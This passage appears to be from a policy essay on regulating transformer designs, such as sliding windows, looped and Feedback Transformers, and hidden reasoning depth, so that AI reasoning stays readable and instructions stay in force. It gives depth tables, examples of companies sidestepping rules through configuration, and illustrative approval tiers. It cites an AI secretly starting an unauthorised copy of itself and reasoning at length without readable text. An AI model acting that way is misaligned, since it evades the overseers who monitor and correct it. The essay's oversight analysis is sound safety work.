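An operator can also keep the instructions in the cache permanently, as StreamingLLM does with the first few tokens. In Mistral 7B's first version, keeping 1,000 tokens of instructions would increase the cache from 0.54 to 0.67 gigabytes. The developer would need to check that the model still follows the instructions as the text after them grows. The cache would still have a fixed size, so the memory definition would exclude this model even though it could always read its instructions. The definition includes full-attention models, but they can lose instructions too. For example, their operators may cut off old text, and models often do badly on texts longer than those they trained on.

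If the aim is to keep instructions in force, it would be more direct to require that the model can always read them and to test whether it obeys them.

### How much would excluding windowed models achieve?

Excluding sliding-window models wouldn't help keep reasoning readable. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying things an AI model could do in secret, such as starting an unauthorised copy of itself, seem to need many steps of reasoning in a row. A sliding window doesn't increase a model's depth, so a windowed model has to write down at least as many of those steps as a comparable model with full attention.

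The memory definition would also exclude few current models, because nearly all recent open models with windowed layers keep some layers that can draw on the whole text. Supporters could reply that the rule is meant for successors, and that it is easier to exclude a design before anyone depends on it.

A more serious problem is that a rule combining the first two definitions would allow a Feedback Transformer that remembers the whole text, since it has ordinary components and a growing memory. Its hidden depth grows with every token, so it could reason at great length without writing anything meaningful. The same rule would exclude the first Mistral 7B.

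### Does a mask set at run time count as architecture?

An operator can give a full-attention model a window without changing its weights. In Li and Cotterell's definition, the mask is part of each attention mechanism, so a model with a new mask is mathematically a different transformer. But a company could reasonably argue that a model's architecture is whatever its developer fixed before training.

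Sheffield and colleagues avoid this question by judging the deployed system as a whole. They calculate depth from the architecture, the training method and the intended settings. Because settings can change the depth, they think the most important figure to track is the greatest depth used in practice. They add that it could also help to know the greatest depth that is easily available and still works well.

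A rule about windows could likewise cover the settings used in training, those used in practice or those that are easily available.

Example:

A company gets approval for a full-attention model under a rule that requires the cache to grow with the text. Its servers later run out of memory during long calls, so an engineer sets the software to keep only the latest 8,192 tokens.

- If the rule covers only settings used in training, the system is still legal, although it now has exactly the kind of memory that the rule was meant to prevent.
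- If the rule covers settings used in practice, the company has broken it by changing one line in a configuration file.
- If the rule covers all easily available settings, no full-attention model can comply, because any operator could add a window.

The third option would work better for hidden depth. If an operator can easily double the number of loops, it makes sense to judge the model at the higher number.

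An application can also shorten the text itself, for example by replacing old messages with a summary. This can remove early instructions, as a window can, but it doesn't involve the mask, so a rule about architecture wouldn't cover it. Sheffield and colleagues don't count such summaries as adding depth, because the information passes through text. Summaries are also easier to oversee, because a person can read one and check whether the instructions are still there, whereas a windowed model's cache holds traces of older text only as numbers.

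Approval of a model would therefore mean little unless the approval specified the mask, the window size, any tokens that stay in the cache permanently, the maximum text length, the number of loops, and how the loops share a cache.

### How could a rule set a threshold?

A fixed limit on depth would mostly restrict the size of models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these depths by hand for four Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length:

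| Model | Depth in gates |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

A depth limit of 10,000 would exclude only the largest of the four interleaved models, although all four belong to the same family. It would allow a model with 91 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. Their program calculates that model's depth as 4,096 for texts of just 512 tokens.

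A higher limit would leave small models a lot of room. Sheffield and colleagues, using their own way of counting depth, found no open model with a written chain of thought that was deeper than 17,000. They put Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, so under a limit of 17,000 it could run all its layers eight times for each token.

A rule could instead limit how fast depth grows as the text gets longer. No known proposal does this, but the published formulas make it easy to try.

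Example:

An inspector compares a model's depth at 1,000 tokens and at 1 million, and the rule allows it to double at most.

- In a full-attention transformer with vectors of 4,000 entries, Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives 75 gates per layer for the shorter text and 85 for the longer one, an increase of 13%.
- In a model with a window of fewer than 1,000 tokens in every layer, the depth stays the same.
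- In a model made of DeltaNet layers, it might rise by about 60%, by a rough estimate.
- In a Feedback Transformer that passes hidden results along at every token, it rises about a thousandfold.

Only the last model fails this test. The test would not catch a model with a large but fixed number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that an ordinary looped model passes no more hidden state from token to token than other transformers do. The rule would therefore also need a limit relative to a standard transformer of similar size.

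The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets separate thresholds for approval and prohibition. Both are cautious because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and the parties can change them after the treaty takes effect. A transformer restriction could set limits on changes to attention in a similar way. The following tiers are an illustration, not a published proposal.

| Change to a tested model | Requirement |
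|---|---|
| Window and share of global layers stay within the tested range | none |
| Shorter window, fewer global layers or longer texts than in the tests | new tests |
| No global layers left, or new recurrent layers | new tests and approval |
| Later layers feed back into earlier ones without passing through readable text | prohibited |

The rule would also have to say when new tests are due. Redwood Research suggests extra reviews after a significant increase in depth, but that trigger wouldn't be set off by a shorter window or the removal of the last global layer. A rule meant to protect instructions or interpretability tools would need its own triggers.

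The tests should use texts several times longer than the window. Otherwise, a windowed model may pass only because it had access to the whole text.
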